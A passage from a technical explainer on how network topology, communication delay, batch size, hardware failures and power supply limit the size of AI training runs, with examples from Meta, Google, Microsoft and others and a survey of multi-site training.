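The design responds to a difference between AI training traffic and ordinary cloud traffic. Cloud services generate millions of small streams, which average out across the available paths. In training, each server sends a few bursts of around 400 Gb/s. Switches usually choose a path with a hash, a calculation on the packet's address fields. When successive tiers make similar choices, several bursts can end up on the same link while other links are idle. Switches make fewer of these choices in a network with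 two tiers and separate planes.

*HPN* (钱, 翟 and 操, 2025) reports that the network improved end-to-end training performance by more than 14.9 percent and had been in production for over a year. The gain reflects several changes made at once, including the second uplink, the rails and the planes, so it doesn't show how much the planes contributed. DeepSeek's test changed only the topology and found no difference in speed. Together, the two cases support using separate planes mainly to save a network tier without losing performance.

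### Oversubscribed upper tiers

An operator can also oversubscribe the lower tier by connecting more accelerators to each lower switch and accepting less bandwidth above it. With 128-port switches, using 96 ports facing down and 32 facing up, a ratio of 3:1, raises the two-tier limit from 8,192 accelerators to 128 × 96 = 12,288. Oversubscribing this tier cannot double the limit, because even with almost every port facing down, it would stay below 128 × 128 = 16,384.

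The savings are larger in a three-tier network. With 1:7 oversubscription between the middle and top tiers, as in Meta's Llama 3 network, a cluster needs about a third fewer switches than a non-blocking one of the same size, which is nearly as few per accelerator as a two-tier network needs.

The disadvantage is that operators have to keep heavy traffic out of the upper tier. When Meta extended its training network toward the size of a whole data center, it made its job scheduler account for the network's layout (Gangidi 2024). Meta also eases the load by sending only data-parallel traffic between buildings, a practice described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA's Spectrum-X networks, by contrast, are typically non-blocking, so that a job should run equally well wherever the scheduler puts it.

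### Scheduled fabrics

An ordinary switch forwards data as soon as it can, and queues form where several streams meet. In a scheduled fabric, the switch at the sender's end holds the data in a large buffer until the switch at the receiver's end is ready for it. This prevents most congestion inside the network but adds a small delay.

AMD rates the congestion performance of a fully scheduled rail network as excellent, but its guide caps the recommended configuration at about 32,000 GPUs, citing technical limitations. For larger clusters, AMD suggests keeping ordinary switches at the lower level and using a scheduled fabric only above them.

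Scheduled switches also use more power. AMD estimates that in a cluster of 2,048 GPUs they draw 156 kW at full load, compared with 69 kW for ordinary switches. The difference is about 2.4 percent of the 3.6 MW that the servers draw.

### Dragonfly networks

In a dragonfly network, engineers divide the switches into groups, connect every switch to all others in its group, and connect every group directly to every other instead of through an upper tier. The shortest route between any two switches crosses at most three links: one in the first group, one between groups and one in the last.

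DeepSeek's comparison lists a dragonfly of 64-port switches with 261,632 endpoints, about four times the limit of a three-tier fat-tree. The total corresponds to 511 groups of 32 switches. Each switch uses 16 ports for accelerators, 31 for its own group and 16 for other groups. The estimated cost is $5,800 per endpoint, between $4,390 for DeepSeek's separate rails and $7,500 for the three-tier fat-tree.

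In this example, each group has 512 accelerators but only about one link to any other group. If all 512 send data to the same group, as neighboring pipeline stages might, they have to share that link. Switches can route some of the data through other groups, but each detour uses two long links instead of one.

A variant called Dragonfly+ makes each group a small two-tier network. With 36-port switches, a group serves 18 × 18 = 324 machines and has 324 links to other groups, so 325 groups can join 105,300 machines. A non-blocking three-tier fat-tree of the same switches can join at most 11,664. However, the Dragonfly+ network can be oversubscribed. *Understanding the oversubscription behaviour of DragonFly+ networks* (2026) gives an expected ratio of 1:2 when each machine sends to a single partner. According to the paper, NVIDIA is expected to use a dragonfly for future scale-up networks of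 288 and 576 GPUs.

### Torus networks with optical circuit switches

Google connects its TPUs without packet switches. Each chip has direct links to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid and its own router, which forwards data bound for other chips. The links at each edge of the grid wrap around to the opposite edge, forming a torus.

The number of ports on a switch does not limit the size of a torus, but paths get longer as the torus grows. In a cube with 16 chips on each side, or 4,096 in total, the most distant chip is eight links away in each of three directions, for 24 in all. Doubling the side to 32 would give 32,768 chips and a longest path of 48 links. In general, the longest path in a cubic torus grows with the cube root of the number of chips (*Shiftfly*, 2026). Ring all-reduces suit this layout because data only moves between neighbors. All-to-all exchanges suit it less well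 because messages take up capacity on many links.

Google added optical circuit switches with its TPU v4. These use small movable mirrors to direct light from one fiber into another without reading the data. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes how they connect the chips. Fixed wiring joins 64 chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, whose six faces have 16 outward links each. The 96 links form 48 pairs from opposite faces, and each pair goes to a different optical switch. With 64 cubes, each of the 48 switches needs 2 × 64 = 128 ports. Google's switches have 136, including eight spares. Port count therefore limits cluster size here as well, since 128 ports can join at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

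The mirrors make the machine easier to use. On earlier TPUs, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips next to each other. With the mirrors, the scheduler can combine any two idle cubes. Google also had to install and test all 1,024 chips and every cable of a TPU v3 system before anyone could use it. The arrangement is still less flexible than a packet network. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that the wiring inside each cube is fixed and that a mirror can only connect fibers that reach the same switch.

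Google moved away from the torus with its TPU 8i. According to *Shiftfly*, the new design joins chips into groups of 32 and connects 36 such groups directly to one another through optical switches, much like a dragonfly network. Any two of its 1,152 chips are at most seven links apart, compared with 16 in a torus with the same number of chips (8 × 12 × 12).

### Why larger racks do not add ports

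Larger scale-up networks reduce the load on all these designs. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs at 7.2 Tb/s per GPU in each direction, nine times the bandwidth of an 800 Gb/s scale-out connection. Tensor and expert parallelism can spread over as many as 72 GPUs without sending traffic outside the rack.

A larger scale-up network also reduces the data that all-reduces send outside it. The GPUs in a rack first add up their numbers over the scale-up network, and each then exchanges only its own share of the sum with other racks. If every GPU in a 72-GPU rack takes part, that share is about 1/72 of the array, compared with 1/8 for an eight-GPU server. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 256 GPUs per scale-up network, 98 percent of all-reduce traffic would stay inside those networks. Raising the scale-out bandwidth from 100 to 400 Gb/s improved their modeled training time by 35.9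 percent with eight GPUs per scale-up network, but by only 8.0 percent with 256.

However, every GPU in the rack still has its own scale-out connection, so a 72-GPU rack takes up 72 ports on the lower switches. At that rate, 8,192 ports can serve 113 complete racks, or 8,136 GPUs. The number of GPUs rises only if the operator uses the lighter load to change the scale-out network. For example, giving each GPU 400 Gb/s instead of 800 would double the ports per switch and raise the two-tier limit to 32,768 GPUs. A rail-only network could have 72 rails, one for each GPU position in a rack, and a single tier of 128-port switches could then connect 9,216 GPUs.

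Scale-up networks also have port limits. The maximum size of a single-tier network depends on the switch's ports and capacity, the number of ports each accelerator uses and the bandwidth it needs, as Xu and colleagues explain. A second tier allows a larger network but adds switches and lengthens paths, as it does outside the rack. Optical switching may be cheaper. One proposal, InfiniteHBD, would use transceivers that can switch circuits to build a scale-up network as large as a data center, at a reported 31 percent of the NVL72's cost, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

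The table below compares the plans. The sizes are not all for the same switch, and the figures for the scheduled fabric and the torus come from specific products.

| Plan | Example | Maximum accelerators | Tiers | Traffic favored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail-optimized | 128 ports at 800 Gb/s | 8,192 | 2 | Between GPUs in the same position | Higher cost, no gain in size |
| Rail-only | Eight rails, 128 ports at 800 Gb/s | 65,536 | 2 per rail | Between GPUs in the same position | Other traffic must pass through servers |
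| Multi-plane | Four planes, 512 ports at 200 Gb/s | 131,072 | 2 per plane | Any | Needs even traffic across planes |
| Oversubscribed | 1:3, 128 ports at 800 Gb/s | 12,288 | 2 | Under the same lower switch | Little bandwidth between lower switches |
| Scheduled | AMD's recommended configuration | About 32,000 | 3 | Bursts that would cause congestion | Limited size, higher power use |
| Dragonfly | 64 ports | 261,632 | None; directly linked groups | Spread evenly over all groups | Few links between any two groups |
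| Torus with optical switches | TPU v4, 128 usable ports per optical switch | 4,096 | None; direct links between chips | Between neighbors | Long paths for all-to-all exchanges |

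## How delay and failures limit a single training run

Three tiers of 128-port switches can connect 524,288 accelerators, but a training run that uses all of them may be less than twice as fast as one that uses a quarter of them. Each training step has a limited amount of arithmetic to divide among the accelerators, and exchanging data between them takes at least as long when there are more of them. Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of machines grows.

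### How long an all-reduce takes

The time for a ring all-reduce is about

2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B* + 2(*N* − 1) × α

*N* is the number of accelerators in the ring, *S* is the size of the array that each one holds, and *B* is the bandwidth at which each can send. α is the delay in each round, the time that even a tiny message needs to reach the next accelerator. The term with *S*/*B* is the time spent moving data, and the rest is delay. For clusters of multi-GPU servers, *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) uses the values of *B* and α between servers, because those slower links dominate the total time.

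Suppose each accelerator holds 1 GB and sends 50 GB/s (an H100's 400 Gb/s link), and each round adds a delay of 5 microseconds. Moving the data takes about 40 milliseconds regardless of the number of accelerators. The delays add up to 10 milliseconds for 1,024 accelerators and 164 milliseconds for 16,384. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore save the larger ring only 20 milliseconds out of 204.

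| Accelerators | Moving the data | Delay, one ring | Delay, grid of rings | Delay, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40 ms | 10 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.10 ms |
| 4,096 | 40 ms | 41 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| 16,384 | 40 ms | 164 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 65,536 | 40 ms | 655 ms | 5.1 ms | 0.16 ms |

A tree almost eliminates the delay because 16,384 accelerators need only 28 rounds. But in the simplest version, each level of the tree passes on the whole array before the next level starts. Moving the data would then take 560 milliseconds instead of 40, according to the formula in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of training methods. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, avoids this with a pair of trees that handle the array in blocks, so different levels can work on different blocks at the same time.

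Hierarchical methods, such as adding up numbers within each rack first, use shorter rings. If 16,384 accelerators form a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns, they can use rings along the rows, then the columns, then the rows again. This takes 508 rounds, compared with 32,766 for a single ring, and each accelerator sends about the same amount of data.

The formula does not always predict the faster method. *SpCCL* (2026) compared NCCL-style rings and trees on the Perlmutter supercomputer, and the rings were faster for arrays of both 50 and 512 mebibytes (MiB, slightly more than a megabyte). Earlier studies found the same for large arrays and attributed it to data flowing steadily around the ring, which keeps the links fully used.

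Meta uses both approaches in its 100,000-GPU runs. Its gradient rings join only the GPUs that hold the same part of different copies of the model. In a test with 98,000 GPUs and 12 copies, 8,192 rings ran at once, each with 12 members and needing 22 rounds. Within a copy, thousands of GPUs may have to collect pieces of the model from one another. For this step, Si and colleagues replaced rings with a method in which GPUs swap data in pairs, then pairs swap with other pairs, and so on. With 4,096 GPUs, this takes 12 rounds instead of 4,095. The team found it fastest to start with the most distant partners, probably because the messages are smallest in the first round and double in size each round after that.

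Software also adds delay to each round. When one GPU sends activations to another, NCCL copies the data through a buffer in chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes. A 50 GB/s link sends 512 kilobytes in about 10 microseconds, so the link can sit idle between chunks on a long path. Meta's library sends data directly from one GPU's working memory to the other's. This and other changes shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12 percent.

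### The limit on batch size

Meta's short rings keep the delay small, but moving the data still takes time. The table below gives estimates for one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model with a batch of 10 million tokens. The estimates are based on 128 GPUs per copy of the model, 400 trillion operations per second per GPU (about 40 percent of an H100's peak) and six operations per parameter for each token.

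| GPUs | Copies of the model | Tokens per copy | Computing time | Time to exchange gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 128 | 78,125 | 3.7 s | 0.25 s |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 9,766 | 0.46 s | 0.25 s |
| 524,288 | 4,096 | 2,441 | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |

The gradient exchange can still take place during the backward pass with 131,072 GPUs, but with 524,288 it takes longer than all the computing, so the step cannot be shorter than 0.25 seconds. Four times as many GPUs therefore make the run at most 1.8 times as fast. Spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs reduces each GPU's share of the gradients, but it also adds tensor-parallel or pipeline traffic and leaves each GPU with smaller matrix multiplications, which run less efficiently.

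A larger batch would give each GPU more to compute between exchanges, and averaging over more text would make the gradient more accurate. While batches are small, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough that more text per step helps little.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a formula proposed by McCandlish and colleagues in 2018 to calculate how much one training step reduces the model's error. A batch of size *b* reduces it by Δ*L*_max / (1 + *b*_crit/*b*), where Δ*L*_max is the maximum reduction, possible only with an unlimited batch, and *b*_crit is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum reduction. A batch four times as large achieves 80 percent of it, which is 1.6 times the progress for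 four times the computation.

The critical batch size depends mainly on how much text the model is trained on. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit for a model with 302 million parameters, which puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. For 10 trillion training tokens, the fit gives about 30 million tokens per batch, although this extrapolates far beyond the small model used for the fit. A batch of that size would triple the computing times in the table, to 0.35 seconds for 524,288 GPUs. Ten times as much text would allow a batch only three times as large, so the run would need 3.4 times as many steps.

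*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training, using the open OLMo models. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off, with a similar pattern in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers then started with a small batch and enlarged it during training, which gave the smaller model slightly better results in 43 percent fewer steps. A very large cluster is thus hardest to use efficiently at the start of a run. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns against simply choosing the largest batch the hardware can handle, since a batch above the critical size can waste training text.

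### A forecast of the largest possible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a mathematical model of how large a three-month training run can be, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP).

Their model treats a language model as a stack of matrix multiplications and leaves out attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter. They also assume that the GPUs never fail and are in eight-GPU servers on a single InfiniBand network with no congestion. A search program looks for the fastest way to combine the types of parallelism.

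When a training run on H100s exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models, efficiency drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. Developers could still train larger models, but each additional GPU would contribute less. Completing 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take about 6 million H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations per second. Three tiers of 512-port switches can connect 33 million GPUs, so in a large multi-plane network, data movement could become the limit while most ports were still free.

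Above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a training run could not finish in three months on any number of GPUs, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a very small matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and they assume 9 microseconds to include network delay. A model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence per step, half of them in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, a run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP needs about 2.2 billion steps, which would fill the three months. Steps in Meta's 98,000-GPU test took about 20 seconds, so current runs are far from this limit.

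Both thresholds are proportional to the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so doubling the batch or halving the number of layers would raise them fourfold. Larger batches mean fewer training steps, and a model with fewer, wider layers has fewer operations that must run one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much using fewer, wider layers would reduce a model's quality. They also tested improvements in hardware.

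| Change to the H100 baseline | Efficient scaling ends at |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Scale-up bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both of these hardware changes | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Critical batch size grows much faster with computation | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The last row shows how uncertain the forecast is. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the one-sixth power of total computation, while the optimistic case uses a power of about one-third, from research by DeepSeek. The fit in *Power Lines* implies a power of about 0.24 if the training text grows with the square root of computation, as it does at 20 tokens per parameter. This suggests that the baseline is somewhat pessimistic. Racks with 72 GPUs in one scale-up network have also moved the hardware slightly closer to the third row. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph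 treat their simpler estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

Meta's runs were too small to test the main threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. In the 98,000-GPU test, each GPU performed about 450 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. Each GPU ran at about 45 percent of the H100's peak, so efficiency had not yet begun to fall noticeably, which matches the model's prediction for runs of that size. But Meta found that failures, which the model leaves out, were already a serious problem.

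### Slow machines and broken links

A ring all-reduce runs at the speed of its slowest link. If one of 16,384 links drops to half its bandwidth, moving the data takes 80 milliseconds instead of 40 for every GPU in the ring. A slow GPU delays a run in the same way.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined five months of records from a training cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The researchers estimated how fast each job would have run without stragglers, which are slow machines or operations. Stragglers made 42.5 percent of jobs at least 10 percent slower. The cause was more often slow computation than slow communication, so a better network would not have solved most of the problem.

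Finding the slow GPU takes some care because all the GPUs appear to be stuck. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta looks for the GPU that spends the least time in exchanges, since the slow one arrives last and barely has to wait for the others. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures that made jobs hang, a related Meta tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

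Broken links do less damage in a multi-plane network, where an adapter that loses one of its four links still has 75 percent of its bandwidth. Araujo and colleagues describe a fault that cut four links at once during an OpenAI training run on 50,000 GPUs. Three of the four affected servers were being used for the run, but it continued. The researchers saw many network failures during training, but very few stopped a job or slowed it significantly.

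Networks that connect accelerators directly through optical links, without packet switches, have fewer alternative paths. The recovery method that OpenAI uses can send data around a broken link through another GPU. *OMRC* (2026) proposes changing the optical connections instead, and reports 5.3 percent higher training throughput when a link fails for 40 seconds.

### Failures at 100,000 GPUs

Most interruptions start outside the network. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of them. The GPUs' memory caused 22.9 percent, and devices on the connections inside the servers caused another 18 percent. Timeouts in the communication software accounted for 9 percent, and some of these may have started in the network.

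The job was interrupted 2.3 times per day for every 1,000 servers, or about once every two and a half hours overall. After each interruption, all the GPUs had to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Even so, the job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

Meta estimates that at 100,000 GPUs a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves as little as 8 minutes out of every 18 for training, or 44 percent. Recovery is slow partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to each other, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Si and colleagues found that some of the work of reconnecting grows with the square of the number of GPUs. They made one stage, creating the main communication group, up to 11 times as fast as in Nvidia's NCCL library.

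The 18-minute figure is surprisingly low compared with the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, and ten-minute recoveries would still leave 80 percent of the time for training. Either servers failed almost three times as often at the larger scale, or the two figures measure different things.

Meta's solution lets the healthy copies of the model keep training when one fails. The failed copy restarts separately and fetches the current state from the others. While it does so, it contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce, so it ends the step with the same parameters as the rest.

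Meta tested once whether training could continue after losing a copy of the model, using 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 copies of 8,192 GPUs each. When the engineers shut down one copy, training stopped for about three minutes and then continued on the other 11 at full speed per GPU. Training paused for about another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. Meta calculated an effective training time of 80 percent by assuming a total pause of three minutes. The two measured pauses total about 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which would reduce effective training time to 72 percent. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first pause to a software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use. They had solutions for both but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

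Losing a copy also means some steps train on less text, which could harm the finished model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use 3 billion parameters per token, removing up to three copies at a time. The models' progress fluctuated after each removal but returned to normal, and the final results were indistinguishable from those of uninterrupted training. The full-scale test was too short to show whether this also holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

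## Why training runs are spread over several sites

Developers spread training over several sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Limits on network size alone seldom require this. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs needs 196 kW including cooling and other overhead, or about 2.7 kW per GPU. The table below applies that figure to the largest non-blocking networks from the earlier sections.

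| Network | Most accelerators | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, 128 ports | 8,192 | 22 MW |
| Two tiers, four planes, 512 ports | 131,072 | 360 MW |
| Three tiers, 128 ports | 524,288 | 1.4 GW |
| Three tiers, four planes, 512 ports | 33,554,432 | 91 GW |

xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis with 350 MW, about what a full four-plane network with two tiers would need. Filling three tiers of 128-port switches would take more than the 1.2 GW that OpenAI plans for its campus in Abilene, Texas. Adding planes to the three tiers raises the requirement to 91 GW, nine times the power that Epoch AI projects for the largest training clusters at the end of the decade.

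### The power available at one place

Electricity is much harder to move than data. Google therefore puts data centers near energy sources and uses its network to pool their computing power (Koley and Singh, 2026, *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*).

Few places in the United States have gigawatts of spare power. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the utility NextEra, has said some sites could readily support 1 GW but 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI looked for gas power plants that stand idle most of the time, as a sign of spare capacity on the grid. The largest it found, in Maryland, has about 800 MW of spare capacity and generates only 2 percent of what it could in a year.

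One large grid connection is also harder to get than several small ones. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months. Utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for a single huge customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. Smaller customers in different regions are easier to replace. The highest-capacity power lines in the country carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A large training cluster can also change its power use by hundreds of megawatts, which makes the grid harder to keep stable.

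Smaller sites can use existing power capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers that agree to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. Some developers have avoided the wait for grid power by installing their own generators, as xAI did for the first stage of Colossus. But at the time of the study, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Supplying that much would require a large gas pipeline or something similar.

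### Construction time, land and permits

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) lists construction schedules, permits and regulation alongside power as reasons for using several campuses. Permits have since become harder to get in some states. New York has banned grid connections for new large data centers, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году*, while Maine's governor blocked a similar moratorium.

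Smaller companies face the same obstacles. In October 2026, WhiteFibre, which rents out GPUs, began selling access to a cluster that combines two data centers 83 km apart. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) links the product to limits on power, land and permits for new campuses.

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, shows how much construction time can matter. Two years ago the site handled ordinary web traffic, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Meta converted it and added new buildings and some structures that were built quickly. Epoch AI describes weatherproof tents, rented data centers and traditional buildings along the length of a business park. Using satellite data, it estimates that the site has 471 MW of power for computing equipment now and will have 1,022 MW in the third quarter of 2028.

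Using existing buildings and putting up tents let Meta start Prometheus sooner than it could have with a new campus. Buildings in one business park probably depend on the same local grid, so spreading Prometheus among them would not have solved a regional power shortage.

### A 10 GW run at 23 sites

Epoch AI used a hypothetical design to examine whether distance between sites would prevent a very large training run. The design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, for a total of 10 GW. A 4,800 km ring of dedicated optical fiber connects them. Epoch AI does not expect these particular plants to supply that much power, but uses them to show how much exists within such an area.

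The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Running for 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as the largest training run at the time. This total is just below the 7 × 10^28 FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect mixture-of-experts training on H100s to become inefficient.

The sites would use data parallelism and exchange gradients once per step. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

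At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). The design's links between neighboring sites run at 6 petabits per second in each direction and would carry the gradients in about 190 milliseconds. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. An exchange therefore takes less than 5 percent of a step, so the 100-day run would last at most five days longer, even if no exchange overlapped with computation.

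A 6 Pb/s link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Such a link no longer looks unrealistic, since Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pb/s as examples of the capacity between two of Meta's regions, though it doesn't give the distance between them.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Constructing the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the GPU racks another $150 billion. The network estimate seems too low, because the published assumptions include no price for transceivers. At 800 Gb/s per channel, the 23 links would need about 345,000 transceivers. At $1,000 each, the price Huang gave for modules inside a data center, they would nearly double the cost of the network, and long-distance modules are more expensive. Even at $10,000 each, the network would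 cost less than $4 billion, under 2 percent of the cost of the data centers and racks.

The effect on training time is less certain because it depends on the batch size. Epoch AI's batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from much smaller runs. The formula in the previous section, which comes from a different fit, gives only about 360 million tokens for the same amount of training text. With that smaller batch, steps would last about 1.5 seconds, and the exchanges could add 14 days instead of five. Tripling the bandwidth would reduce the delay to about six days, and overlapping the exchanges with computation would reduce it further.

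Despite these results, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get the power. Long-distance links add points of failure and complicate scheduling and checkpointing. Companies with several sites also have to deal with several sets of regulators, find skilled workers in each place and get permits to lay fiber across state lines. A campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, and a future method that needs more communication might work only on a campus. Epoch AI therefore predicts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on distant ones, and that they will combine sites for clusters of more than 10 GW.

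### Which runs have used several sites

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) contains the clearest statement about a finished model. It reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously on TPU v4 chips in multiple data centers. Google split each copy of the model only among chips in the same pod, a group of 4,096, and used data parallelism between pods. The largest job spent 97 percent of its time on useful training steps, so using several data centers did not make it unreliable.

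Google did not publish how many data centers it used to train Gemini Ultra or how far apart they were. Patel and colleagues describe three Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, about 24 km from each other, and a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln. They expected Google to combine these campuses for later training runs, but do not say that Gemini Ultra was trained there.

Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings. From a rough estimate of the model's training computation, it calculates that Google needed 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 chips each, and it guesses that these were in two to four buildings.

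OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but has not published their locations or sizes. Meta says it trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings.

The evidence for Meta's newer Muse models is less direct. Lee and colleagues write that Meta trained them on the first phase of Prometheus, and that the cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings that work as a single machine. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs. A Muse run probably used more than one building, but Lee and colleagues do not say so.

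Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are much farther apart, at about 1,100 km. The first data center on the Wisconsin campus was operating by June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Microsoft designed the network at each campus for hundreds of thousands of GPUs and connected the campuses with a wide-area network reserved for AI traffic. The company laid about 190,000 km of new fiber in the United States in one year, much of it for this network.

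Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel between the two campuses, a small delay compared with training steps of several seconds. Microsoft said in 2025 that its AI network could carry up to 400 Tb/s. If all of that capacity were available between the two campuses, they could exchange the gradients of a 405-billion-parameter model in about 16 milliseconds, plus the travel time. Exchanging the gradients of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take almost three seconds. The network could therefore support synchronous training for models of the smaller size, but hardly for the larger.

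Microsoft appears to use the connection differently. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, "typically anchors in a single site", according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. The other campus can handle work that needs less communication, such as generating synthetic training data or reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error. The article does not name any model that Microsoft trained at both campuses. It is also a weaker source than a statement from Microsoft, because its publisher discloses using GPT-5 to write parts of it.

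Google has likewise not said that it uses its newest network, Virgo, to its full capacity. Virgo can join 134,000 TPUs in one fabric and extend across several data centers. Koley and Singh write that Google's software can combine up to a million chips in one logical cluster, but they do not mention a training run of that size. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, from November 2026, cites Virgo as evidence that the shift to several sites has begun, but does not name a model trained that way either.

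| Model or network | Distance | Scale | Did one run span sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Not published | Several pods of 4,096 TPUs | Yes, several data centers |
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | About 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs (estimate) | Yes, according to Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | Not published | Yes, several clusters; locations unknown |
| Llama 4 | Not published | More than 100,000 GPUs | Yes, several buildings |
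| Muse, on Prometheus | One business park | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the cluster | Probably, several buildings |
| Microsoft Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs per campus | No run named |
| Google Virgo | Not published | Up to a million TPUs | No run named |

Where the distance is known, the buildings were close together. The longest distance that Epoch AI mentions for a synchronous run is 1,000 km, in a test where NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers. Google is also studying methods that would tolerate longer delays (Google DeepMind, 2026).

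### Campuses of a gigawatt or more

Meanwhile, developers are building much larger single campuses. Meta's next cluster, Hyperion, has a site more than three times the size of Central Park. Epoch AI projects that its computing equipment will draw 1,632 MW, over three times what Prometheus has now, but none of it is running yet. Crusoe, a data center developer, has described a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW, the same power capacity as Epoch AI's 23-site design.

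The Colossus 2 campus combines 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, though a single training run may not have used all 550,000. The total is slightly more than the 524,288 that three tiers of 128-port switches can connect at full bandwidth, so the network limit begins to matter at this size. But an operator can get around it with parallel planes or some oversubscription, both of which are much easier than opening a second campus.

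These projects support Epoch AI's prediction that companies will first make individual sites as large as they can. They are weaker evidence against distributed training, because the companies building them are also connecting their sites. An executive quoted in Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* said Meta is planning gigawatt data centers with millions of GPUs across multiple regions. If Prometheus and Hyperion reach their projected sizes, a run that used both would have about 2.7 GW for its computing equipment, 60 percent more than Hyperion could provide alone.

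## Training in step across buildings and regions

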